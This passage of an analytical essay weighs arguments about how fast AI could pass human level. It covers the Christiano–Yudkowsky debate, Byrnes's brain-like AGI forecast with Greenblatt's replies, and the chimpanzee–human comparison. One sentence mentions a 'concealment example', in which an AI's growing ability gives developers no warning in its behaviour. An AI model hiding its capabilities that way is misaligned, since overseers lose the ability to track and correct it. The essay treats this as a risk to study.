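The four-year doubling therefore requires an AI strong enough to spread through the economy despite the barriers, perhaps within a year, and then to double output over the next four. During those five years, the AI must be too weak to build something much stronger, and no rival laboratory can find a better design. Yudkowsky asked what kind of AI that would be, and why nobody would manage to build a much stronger one in five years. He could think of one scenario, in which somebody uses a fluent language model on Twitter to persuade voters in a few rich countries to accept open borders and more housing. He granted that this might double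 output over four years, but said that everyone would still die afterwards.

The objection is strong if the barriers cover nearly all of the economy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who joined the conversation on 21 September, doubted that they do. She thought huge gains could come from work that governments mostly leave alone and customers never see, such as software, chip design, manufacturing and shipping logistics. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its chips. Yudkowsky replied that this use would soon reach its limit. He also suspected that ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, though he was less sure of that.

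Christiano added that he would look for the start of explosive growth in the industry that makes computers, data centres and everything they need, since nobody expects it to begin with housing or health care. That industry was then worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He expected it, together with AI research, to reach 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over the work of improving AI.

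Output can double in four years even if rules keep AI out of half the economy and that half doesn't grow at all. The other half would have to triple, which takes growth of about 32% a year. If the closed part is four fifths of the economy, the remaining fifth has to become six times as large, which takes about 57% a year. Both rates are extraordinary, but Christiano already predicts growth of that sort. Barriers would do more harm to his forecast if the open industries ran short of something only the closed ones could supply, such as land or electricity.

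Yudkowsky also conceded that if AI could improve every stage of chip production without running into other bottlenecks, that would matter more to his own scenario than he usually assumed. World output might rise by only about 10% while the industry that makes computing hardware quadrupled. Someone watching output alone would then mistake a large step towards superintelligence for a good year for the economy.

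### The burden of proof

Yudkowsky objects to the form of Christiano's essay as much as to its content. He thinks Christiano goes through the reasons to expect a jump, argues that each might be wrong, and each time returns to smooth progress as if it needed no defence. Yudkowsky imagined an essay that starts from a fast takeoff instead and shows that each argument for a slow takeoff is inconclusive. It would reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

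He also complained that the essay is too abstract because it doesn't describe a particular AI that doubles the economy and then fails to improve much for four years. He suspects that readers picture a competitive manufacturing industry in which many small improvements add up to about 10% a year. Such industries exist, but he thinks Christiano has to show that AI will become one.

This is fair as a criticism of the essay, but Christiano did give reasons for his default in the conversation that followed. He expects AI to develop like early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, solar panels or genome sequencing. He said people had looked at all the examples they could find, and almost none resembled the AI Yudkowsky describes. His explanation was that inventions tend to start small, and by the time one matters a great deal, many people are working on it and its progress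 has become more predictable. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, because he thought people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry and a measure that produce one.

A commenter on the *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* counted discontinuities using a table that records, for each technology, whether there was plausibly a discontinuity and how big it was. The commenter got a rate of big discontinuities much higher than the 5% that kept coming up in the discussion. The commenter's further examples included the Bessemer process for making cheap steel, the two chemical processes that together made aluminium cheap, the de Laval nozzle, which accelerates gas to supersonic speed, and the printing press, which the commenter later marked as probably wrong.

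The count gives Yudkowsky some support, but less than it might seem. The word "plausibly" leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever compiled the table, and the printing press shows how easily a technology can be included because it makes a good story. A sudden fall in the cost of making steel is also much smaller than a sudden change in world output. Even so, if big jumps occur in well over one technology in twenty, we can't treat a smooth takeoff as nearly certain. Christiano doesn't treat it that way either, since he gives a fast takeoff about a 30% chance.

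Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how far to trust trends. Christiano thinks extrapolation has worked extraordinarily well compared with other ways of forecasting. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the computing power of a human mind at ten trillion operations a second. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky said Moravec got the hardware right and everything he derived from it wrong, because he left out progress in algorithms. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec had tied human-level AI to the $1,000 computer, which would put it around 2030 and make him one of the better forecasters of his time. Yudkowsky took their reading as an example of people deciding afterwards which trend line they should have followed.

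### Who should get credit

Christiano's most effective reply was about track records. Yudkowsky had said that people who accept arguments like Christiano's keep being surprised by developments such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano answered that GPT-3 was much closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky expected. He said that if sudden jumps are normal, Yudkowsky should be predicting some before the end of the world, such as a product that comes from nowhere and earns $100 billion a year. To Christiano, Yudkowsky instead seemed to be saying that anything could happen, so he should lose a little credit each time something boring happened.

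Christiano suggested a way to score his and Yudkowsky's predictions. Suppose that Yudkowsky gives each of five possible surprises a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If the events are independent, Yudkowsky gives a 33% chance that none happens and Christiano gives 77%, so that result would favour Christiano by a factor of about 2.4. Exactly one surprise would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 2, and exactly two would favour him by nearly 10. Christiano would therefore gain slowly in years without surprises and could lose those gains quickly, but Yudkowsky would have to name the events and give his odds first.

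Yudkowsky mostly declined to make specific near-term predictions. He said that he and Christiano would both forecast the next few years by extending the available trends, as any good forecaster does, and he claimed to know more about the end of the process than about the years before it. He couldn't have said in 2015 that Go in particular would break its trend, so he would have needed to bet across many trends without knowing which would break. He also argued that Christiano can't earn credit for finding GPT-3 unsurprising unless he said beforehand that he expected it. Yudkowsky gives some credit to Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for predicting it.

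Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, an onlooker should start to think, weakly, that the world looked more like the one Christiano described. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence might favour Christiano by a factor of about 20. The two later found a few other questions on which their odds differed, including one about mathematics competitions.

Christiano has the stronger argument here. Yudkowsky can't claim both that history keeps vindicating his view and that his view makes no unusual predictions until the end. In AlphaGo's case, he had not disagreed with the forecasters who gave it a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol. But a view can be true even if it can rarely be tested early. The exchange defeats Yudkowsky's claim to a better track record but doesn't affect his arguments about precursors and thresholds.

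### What the objections do to smooth capability

Regulation and slow adoption could keep the four-year criterion from being met even if AI's abilities improve smoothly. During the conversation, Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky might not expect the technology to be much jumpier than Christiano did. Yudkowsky had said that going from below human ability to above it could take two hours in the middle of rapid self-improvement, or a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Cotra pointed out that a couple of years is roughly what Christiano believes.

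Christiano described a case in which the criterion fails even though ability never jumps. AI's output doubles once a year for several years, with no effect on the physical economy. Then AI takes over AI research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on, so all the remaining ones fit into about a year. By the time AI is strong enough to transform the economy, there is no time for a four-year doubling. Christiano thought this case was unlikely but coherent.

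Yudkowsky does not think Christiano's supporters can drop the prediction about economic output and keep the rest of the argument. He said that if their reasoning was wrong about the economy, they should doubt the whole way of thinking. He has a point, because Christiano also relies on the profits from weak AI to explain why progress will be smooth. If rules stop weak AI from earning money, investors have less reason to fund it, fewer people look for improvements, and someone is more likely to find a large one later. Regulation could then lead to a jump in ability as well. But this depends on regulation keeping investment out, and Christiano expected investors to fund AI largely in the hope of future profit. He also thought AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just by taking over existing spending on technology research.

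Ability also grows smoothly in the concealment example. But this example is more worrying for safety than a failed economic forecast, because developers could measure every step of an AI's progress and still get no warning from its behaviour.

Only the argument about precursors concerns capability itself. If nineteen ideas give an AI little ability and the twentieth gives it most of what it will ever have, money spent on the nineteen won't smooth the change. Christiano answers that people will find some slower or more expensive way to get most of the ability without the twentieth idea. The examples of Bitcoin and the Wright brothers don't show whether that is true of intelligence. By the end of the day's conversation, the two had made the question more specific. Christiano did not think GPT-3 lacked any "core of generality", and expected larger models with routine changes to rise gradually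 to human level. Yudkowsky thought reaching human level would take at least one big change in how the models work.

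## The case that a new kind of algorithm would pass the human range quickly

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that reaching human level will take a big change in how AI works. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that LLMs will never become superintelligent, whatever companies add to them. He expects superintelligence to come instead from a kind of AI not yet discovered, which he calls brain-like AGI. He thinks it will do little of interest until its developers have nearly finished it, and will then pass human ability after very little further research.

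Byrnes states his belief that LLMs will fall short but does not try to prove it. He adds that we will probably find out soon, and asks what would follow if he is right.

### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out knowing nothing. People with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. The instructions for growing the brain also have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", and that LLMs lack it.

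Nobody knows what the algorithm is. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six layers do. Byrnes points out that if one of them were complete and correct, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that does everything the cortex does, but existing simulations are far too simple to do that.

Several readers doubted that the cortex was the right place to look. One, who had built models of the basal ganglia, a set of structures deeper in the brain, thought the cortex, roughly like an LLM, builds a large model that predicts the world. On that view, LLMs lack the deeper structures, and AGI might be an LLM with some extra parts. Another reader pointed out that several rivals to the transformer match it but do not substantially beat it, and inferred that most progress comes from scale. A third answered that the rivals may all share the limits of one general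 approach. That is fair, since they all learn from text in much the same way, but it shows only that a much better algorithm is possible.

### Why a brain-like system would show little at first

An LLM gets most of its ability by imitating human writing, because it outputs the text it predicts would come next. If experts tend to write a certain thing in a certain situation, so will the LLM. It can therefore get close to human ability without rediscovering what people already know, but Byrnes thinks it will struggle to go far beyond that level.

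Byrnes thinks people learn differently from LLMs. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means rather than repeating it in similar situations. In the companion post, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that competent behaviour in brains comes entirely from reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries things and does more of whatever brings reward. Deaf children in Nicaragua even created a language that nobody had shown them, Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes says an LLM that had never seen grammatical language would not produce any. A reader objected that Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel had got groups of AI agents to invent meaningful signals in 2017. But those agents learned by pursuing goals together and had no human text to imitate, so the experiment fits Byrnes's distinction fairly well.

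A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond that.

LLMs lengthen the time a new method would spend in obscurity, because it will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't. LLMs can already do a great deal, so a method that got that far would have to use language and do serious intellectual work. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would stop such a method before superintelligence but wouldn't have stopped it earlier. He therefore expects nearly all the work to come before the first impressive result. Until then, he expects the field to look like probabilistic programming does now, with some enthusiasts, a few niche uses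 and little interest from anyone else.

### Thirty person-years or fewer

Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence will take 0–30 person-years of research. Thirty person-years is sixty people working for six months. He reads *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, as putting the same gap at millions of person-years. A system counts as impressive here if it helps with AI research, opens up a large new market or is just visibly intelligent, and LLMs met that standard some time ago.

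He thinks at most two calendar years will pass between the point when the method seems irrelevant to AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. It might take as little as a week, within a single training run. He expects training from scratch to adult human ability to take perhaps a couple of weeks, because developers will have made training fast while the method was still obscure.

Byrnes also expects training to need perhaps a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. A reader put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. On those figures, training an AGI would cost around $13,000 if Byrnes is right.

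Once a system reached human level, its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, and make a million copies that share what they learn. Byrnes thinks this would already amount to superintelligence, so he gives self-improvement a smaller role than Yudkowsky does. An AI that was excellent at AI research would owe that skill to a general ability to figure things out, and by the time it had that ability, the critical part of takeoff would be over.

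The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rough formula in 2014 that makes the difference clear:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect LLMs to bring a fast takeoff usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI researchers will make optimisation power rise even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low all the way from the first impressive result to superintelligence, so ordinary human effort will be enough for a fast takeoff.

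### What would hold it at human level?

Christiano's point about trade-offs suggests that developers could use extra scale, speed and copying before human level, so not all of these advantages would remain unused until then. Byrnes answers that this may be true of any one ingredient but not of all of them. He argues that slow progress would require a specific problem that is slow to fix, one that lets the system do impressive things clearly on the way to AGI but still keeps it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't see what that problem would be. If developers did get stuck on a detail, he thinks they could look it up in some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would become much easier to use once somebody understood the brain's algorithm in outline.

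Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, named computation as a bottleneck in a reply to the post. He expects the first systems of the new kind to use it far less efficiently than the brain does. They might need 1,000 times the computation a brain does in a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating those experts at some tasks. Closing this efficiency gap would take a lot of algorithmic research, and he doubts that old neuroscience papers would let anyone skip it. In the meantime, developers might have to wait for more chips.

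By the reader's estimate, a thousand lifetimes would take 3 × 10^26 operations, about fifteen times as many as training GPT-4, and cost about $200 million. That is within a large AI company's budget but beyond a small group's, which fits Greenblatt's forecast that someone with a huge cluster will automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. But at that price, a shortage of chips would not delay a large company for long, especially if, as Greenblatt notes, the data centres for LLMs were still available. His bottleneck therefore depends mostly on how long the algorithmic research takes.

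Byrnes began to answer this point, then stopped to ask what algorithmic progress in LLMs had consisted of. Greenblatt said that much of it was secret and that nobody outside the companies had a good account of what had happened since GPT-3.

### Crude versions, LLMs and human data

Greenblatt also expects the new method to work badly before it works well. This is Christiano's argument about slightly worse AI, and Greenblatt points out that it applies whether or not AGI is an LLM. Byrnes accepts that a crude version will come first, but replies that it won't impress anyone because it won't do anything LLMs can't, and that it may still come only 0–30 person-years of work before superintelligence. His reply is consistent, but it makes his estimate hard to test in advance, because he can count any number of unimpressive systems as work done before the threshold.

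Developers might also combine a crude version of the new algorithm with LLMs, and its first effects would then be improvements to existing products. Byrnes is sceptical because he thinks the cortex's algorithm is the key insight, and that the brain's other tricks are either useless to LLMs or already familiar to their developers.

Greenblatt then suggested adding imitation to the new algorithm. Developers could train it on far more human data than any person sees, which would raise its ability while it was still weak. Byrnes asked him to picture a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat, by reflex, whatever Bob says in the same situation. Byrnes thought the module would hinder her understanding. He thought predicting what Bob would say would help her, but that is a different skill from copying him. Greenblatt answered that what the training is called doesn't matter, as long as human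 data makes ability rise more continuously through the human range.

Greenblatt's argument is stronger here, because Alice's reflex is only one way to use human data and probably a bad one. Developers could train the new system to predict people, which Byrnes agrees would help, or let it consult an LLM. But if these mixtures turn out no better than LLMs, Byrnes's estimate would not change, because nothing impressive by his standard would have happened yet.

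A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. Greenblatt thinks someone could explain the core of modern LLMs in 30 pages, yet LLMs took many years of research to reach their present level, and the brain looks much more complex to him. Byrnes thinks people overstate the brain's complexity, but he accepts that a simple idea can take decades to find. His example is causal inference, which confused researchers until Judea Pearl and others found an elegant framework for it. That kind of delay comes before the first impressive result, whereas much of the work on LLMs came after it. GPT-3 was impressive in 2020, and companies have since spent years and enormous sums improving on it. Byrnes can answer that imitation made LLMs impressive unusually early in their development, so his estimate depends heavily on that explanation.

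### Did evolution build the brain in useful steps?

Another reader thought the brain's history was evidence against Byrnes's view. Evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so it must have built the brain's algorithm from many innovations that helped on their own. If so, we shouldn't expect an algorithm that does nothing until every part is in place. The reader conceded that one innovation might still have supplied most of the value.

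Someone else replied that researchers who copy the brain may find its parts in a different order than evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Rat brains may already contain all the important ideas. In that case, evolution still had to grow extra blood vessels and prevent brain cancer to scale the brain up from rats to humans, while a programmer can scale up an algorithm by changing one number and buying more chips.

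Byrnes said that nothing about evolution counted against his claim. He is right about the first version of the argument, since a step can be useful to a small animal without producing anything an LLM can't do. The reader then offered a version that is harder to dismiss, in which the brain relies on 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. The genome has room for that many. Researchers might find enough of them to build an early AGI, perhaps one that is extremely expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled person, and then need a long time to find the rest.

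Six remaining innovations would take 30 person-years in total if each took ten people six months, or 3,000 if each took a hundred people five years. The cortex could have a fairly simple core in either case.

### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt does not rule out a jump, and thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate the possibility. In the same discussion he gave these rough figures:

| Event | Probability |
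|---|---|
| A small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (Nvidia chips for AI) goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI | about 3% |
| A sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress occurs before AI can fully automate AI research | about 10% |
| A jump of that size occurs at some point before extreme superintelligence | about 20% |
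| LLMs, with additions such as reinforcement learning, are the main route to AGI, if AGI arrives before 2035 | about 65% |
| Superintelligence comes basically from scaling up LLMs | perhaps 30% |

The 3% applies only if other groups are not deliberately holding back, for example because of government rules. Greenblatt's event has to happen within two weeks, whereas Byrnes allows up to two years, so the 3% is not the probability that Byrnes is right. Greenblatt mostly expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, depending on what one counts, so his range overlaps with Byrnes's. He thinks it possible, though unlikely, that each increase in computation will bring much larger gains near human level, and that AI will then cross the human range in months or even weeks.

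His expectation of a slower takeoff doesn't depend much on LLMs, since he sees about a 35% chance that something else will be the main route to AGI even if it arrives before 2035. It depends more on his belief that new abilities usually take a lot of compute when they first appear.

Greenblatt thinks the huge investment in AI favors a slower takeoff by a factor of about two, because gradualists predicted it and their opponents made no prediction. That would lower someone's confidence in a fast takeoff from 90% to 82%. Byrnes had rejected similar reasoning in an earlier exchange with Christiano. He said his belief in a fast takeoff had no more bearing on LLM revenue than his belief in plate tectonics. Christiano replied that a fast takeoff can happen only if systems short of AGI don't transform the world first, so at some point their growing revenue must count against it. Christiano is right,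 but the revenue would have to become very large before it was strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

### What Byrnes and others have said since

Byrnes has since changed how he describes LLMs but not his forecast of takeoff. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, that "plateau" was the wrong word for what he expected of LLMs. Chess programs haven't reached a plateau, because they keep getting better at chess. He now says that LLMs may likewise keep improving in many ways and still never match the brain in others. He admitted that LLMs can probably do more than he would have guessed earlier. He still expected the new method to go from almost complete obscurity to radical superintelligence in two years or less.

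Byrnes imagines millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data. He doubts they would build up science and technology as people did. An LLM keeps most of its knowledge in its weights, adjustable values that stay fixed in ordinary use. Anything new has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. Byrnes thinks an LLM might come up with a new mathematical concept but could not keep building on it for months.

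Liron suggested that another program could take notes and retrain the model every few days. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), Byrnes argues more generally that imitation cannot produce continual learning, however large the context window. Continual learning is a system's ability to keep learning from its own experience and retain what it learns. Byrnes leaves aside whether a retraining loop could work, but says that if it did, the ability would come from the code that gathers data and retrains the model.

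Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, also sees a serious gap here. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he cites Byrnes and argues that companies would not need to build skills into their models in advance if the models could learn as people do. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle. Amodei thought there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If a company adds continual learning to LLMs, the first version may learn slowly and unreliably. One reader of Byrnes's post hoped for this, because people could then watch a system improve itself before it became very good at doing so.

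Liron also compared LLMs to aeroplanes and brain-like AGI to rockets. Byrnes added that inventing a heat-resistant tile for a rocket doesn't improve aeroplanes and earns no money, so he worries about obscure research that people dismiss because it doesn't improve LLMs. The analogy illustrates how a part could stay useless until the whole machine was ready, but it isn't evidence that AI research works this way.

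Scott Alexander expects a much smoother change of method. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he argues that companies will turn to new methods when LLMs stop improving with scale, and that a new method will most likely start where LLMs stop and continue at the same rate. Byrnes could accept the starting point, since he thinks nobody will pay attention to the new method until it beats LLMs, but he disputes the rate. Alexander also notes that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, which they have now done. This may weaken his argument, because a new method that can use all that computation at once has more room for a jump.

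### How much work remains after the first impressive result

Byrnes compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, though he called the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt replied that, by this analogy, LLMs would automate a large share of human work before a new method, using vast computation over a year or two, beat the best people. That would take far more than a small group with a few chips. World output could also meet Christiano's four-year criterion before the sudden final step. Byrnes told Liron that he expected catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job loss, but he had no firm opinion about what LLMs would do in the near term.

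Byrnes and Greenblatt agree that AI has plenty of room to improve beyond human level and that crude versions of a new method will precede good ones. They disagree about how much work it would take to get from the first result that LLMs cannot match to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks 30 person-years would probably be enough, which a small team could complete before many people had noticed. Greenblatt thinks developers would still have to make the method perhaps a thousand times more efficient, while already running it on enormous clusters and putting it to use.

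## What the gap between chimpanzees and humans shows

Nobody knows yet how much work it would take to get from an AI of nearly human ability to one far beyond it, but human evolution may have crossed a similar gap. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived millions of years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Their brains have mostly the same design, though the human brain is three to four times as large. Yet humans build nuclear power stations, and chimpanzees don't get even a tenth of the way to building one. If a modest change to an ape's brain could make that much difference, perhaps a modest change to an AI could too.

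Yudkowsky used this argument in his 2008 debate with Hanson, and Christiano has called it the best argument for a fast takeoff. Christiano accepts that takeoff would probably be fast if AI slightly below human level were as useless as a chimpanzee, but he denies that it would be that useless.

### How the two brains differ

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split between the chimpanzee and human lineages to 5.5–6.3 million years ago. *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* collects other estimates, which range from about 5 million to 10.6 million years ago. The argument works about equally well with any of these dates, because animals had been evolving brains for more than 500 million years before the split.

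*What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?*, a survey of such arguments, gives neuron counts for the whole brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* and *The uniqueness of the human brain* give counts for the cerebral cortex.

| | Chimpanzee | Human | African elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 28 billion | 86 billion | about 250 billion |
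| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | about 8 billion | about 16 billion | 5.6 billion |

The total number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence. Most of an elephant's neurons, for example, are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. In the cortex, humans have only about twice as many neurons as chimpanzees. That ratio is rough, because average counts for the human cortex range from 10 to 21 billion across studies, and individuals vary widely. The lowest individual count, 7.2 billion, is below the estimate for a chimpanzee. Presumably that person could talk, so if the count was right, the number of neurons can't fully explain the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

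The human cortex looks like a larger version of an ape's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that the human cortex has about as many neurons as expected for a primate with a brain that size. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, humans have the same cortical layers as other great apes and the same proportions of each cell type. But humans have more of the cortex's repeating units and more areas with distinct functions.

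The evolution of a larger human brain may not have required much genetic change. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on lab-grown brain tissue. One stage in the division of the cells that give rise to neurons took 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 in chimpanzee tissue. Small changes in gene regulation could have prolonged growth and so produced a much larger brain.

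The familiar claim that human and chimpanzee genomes differ by about 1% understates the difference. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* found that 12.5–27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another species, partly because repetitive stretches are hard to compare. But we can't tell from either percentage how many of the changes affected the brain.

Technology took much longer to change than the brain did. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. Handaxes appeared less than 2 million years ago and then changed little for over a million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Most of the difference between humans' and chimpanzees' effects on the world therefore appeared while human brains were changing very little.

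### What evolution selected for

Christiano thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing selected them for usefulness. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at science would not leave many more descendants. Simple changes might have made apes far better at technology, but natural selection had little tendency to favour them. Much of the benefit of intelligence also goes to the group, while selection acts mainly on individuals. Someone who passes on what they know to the next generation may gain almost nothing by it.

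The traits that selection favours can also change quickly. If a new way of life makes intelligence more useful for reproduction, intelligence may rise very fast by evolutionary standards, even though the number of surviving offspring, which selection acts on directly, has changed smoothly. Christiano says that AI research as a whole won't go through a similar shift, because developers will be trying to make AI useful all along. He says that in ordinary technology, too, features that nobody is working on often change abruptly.

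In an interview, Christiano said it was conceivable that a mind as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would far outperform humans at both. He also wrote that an AI equivalent of a chimpanzee, built to be useful, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in 2018. These are guesses, but his argument depends on something like them, because AI can become very useful early only if a mind well short of human intelligence can be very useful.

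As a writer at MIRI noticed, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also think evolution selected only weakly for general intelligence. They count this as a reason to expect a fast takeoff. It is certainly a reason to think that people who aim directly at intelligence could reach it sooner than the history of life suggests. But that is evidence about when AGI will arrive, not about whether the last step will be large.

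Christiano also used probability to limit how much the comparison can show. Suppose that, before looking at any apes, someone would have said that if intelligence isn't prone to jumps, there was still a 50% chance of evolution neglecting useful intelligence for a long time and then suddenly favouring it. If such a change in selection would produce a leap like ours, the leap had at least a 50% chance of happening even if intelligence isn't prone to jumps. Seeing the leap can then at most double the odds that intelligence is prone to jumps, so a person who started at 10% should end at no more than about 18%.

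Yudkowsky answered that theories that explain away an inconvenient case often deserve a low prior probability. If the person had given the story only a 5% chance, the odds could rise by up to a factor of 20, which would turn 10% into 69%.

Christiano has the stronger argument about evolution's short-sightedness, because biologists believed in it long before anyone used it to defend a slow takeoff. But his explanation also requires that an easy improvement was available for a long time, which is much less certain.

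### A small change that brings many abilities

Yudkowsky's main reply is that, whatever selection favoured, the result shows how minds can be built. He points out that chimpanzees have the genes they do because those genes helped them live as chimpanzees. If evolution adds fairly few genes to these, the animal can learn chemistry, metallurgy and everything else a power station requires. Selection can't have prepared it for each subject separately, since its ancestors practised none of them. In his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side", meaning that some changes in design bring a great many abilities at once.

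Yudkowsky also thinks Christiano's explanation leaves too much out. Predicting AI from evolution would require explaining how ability depended on the amount of evolutionary optimization, and then how that relationship changes when engineers select for usefulness. Yudkowsky tried to do the first part in his 2013 technical report. He complains that Christiano only points out that the circumstances are different.

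Christiano's rule that a slightly worse version comes first held in human evolution. Yudkowsky's example is *Homo erectus*, which he calls a slightly worse human. It had a brain perhaps two-thirds the size of ours, made handaxes and survived for well over a million years, but had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano can answer that nobody selected *Homo erectus* for usefulness either.

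Yudkowsky concedes that neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved under selection for generality, so we should expect generality to develop somewhat differently when engineers aim at it. He thought that GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without being told their rules, were less deeply intelligent than a chimpanzee, yet each outperformed chimpanzees on a wide range of tasks. This was because gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, can absorb far more data than any animal sees in its life. It adjusts a network's values a little at a time to reduce its errors.

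There may therefore be two routes to broad ability, one through shallow learning from enormous amounts of data and another through a deeper design like our own. Yudkowsky argues that developers could still find the second even if the first works. A slow takeoff would require systems on the shallow route to transform the economy before anyone found the deeper design. The chimpanzee comparison suggests that the deeper design exists, but it doesn't establish which will happen first. If someone did find that design, developers could scale it up far faster than evolution can enlarge a brain.

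### Culture

Richard Ngo at first found the comparison fairly convincing, but he said in a published conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021) that he changed his mind after looking into the details. He came to think that part of the human leap was due to a sharp shift in culture, and that AI training won't contain a similar shift.

On this explanation, people are much better than chimpanzees at learning from each other, so each generation can start from what earlier ones discovered. A person alone isn't much better than a chimpanzee at working things out. Individual brains might have improved gradually for millions of years, with little visible effect until our ancestors could pass on enough of what they knew.

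Comparisons between the species give this some support. When psychologists gave chimpanzees and small children the same tests, the chimpanzees did nearly as well at memory tasks and at understanding simple physical systems, but much worse at learning by imitation. Parrots can pronounce words but have no language of their own, so language takes more than the right vocal organs. Chimpanzees have traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but these don't build on one another as human techniques do. The long delay between the appearance of modern brains and the start of farming also fits, since a better brain alone would not explain why so much happened in the last 12,000 years.

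But the evidence doesn't show that culture was the only thing that changed. A child who understands what an adult is trying to do will copy the adult better, so learning from others may depend on general intelligence. One commenter thought it would be a strange coincidence if general reasoning and the ability to support culture had appeared at about the same time for unrelated reasons. Scientists and inventors also discover things nobody taught them. The tests on small children can't settle this, because much of the difference between adult humans and adult chimpanzees develops later.

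In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope tries to estimate how much difference culture made. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields. Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two small learning adjustments every second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In the same time, evolution makes one adjustment to the species' genes. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, Pope calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

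The figure is extremely rough, because nobody knows how to compare half a second of learning with a generation of natural selection. But it would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for the arrival of culture to look like a small change.

Pope argues that AI developers waste nothing on this scale. They put most of their computation into one large training run, whereas evolution in effect ran billions of short ones and threw away the results. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each also uses much more computation than the last. If every model uses four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only a third as much as the newest one:

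1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

Even a perfect way of reusing the old computation would then add only a third to the new model's total.

LLMs also start with an enormous written culture, because they learn from most of what people have published. Our ancestors had little to gain from a talent for language while nobody around them spoke, and they couldn't build up a language without that talent. Once both began to grow, each sped up the other. LLM developers can improve a model's ability to use human knowledge without waiting for that knowledge to accumulate.

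AI's lack of continual learning, which Byrnes describes, may still be a bottleneck like evolution's. A method that let millions of copies keep and share their discoveries would be rather like the arrival of culture. The gain should be much smaller than the one Pope describes, because running the models takes nowhere near a billion times as much computation as training them. But it could still matter, and Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AIs help with AI research or gather their own training data. He expects either to bring a less abrupt change than culture did.

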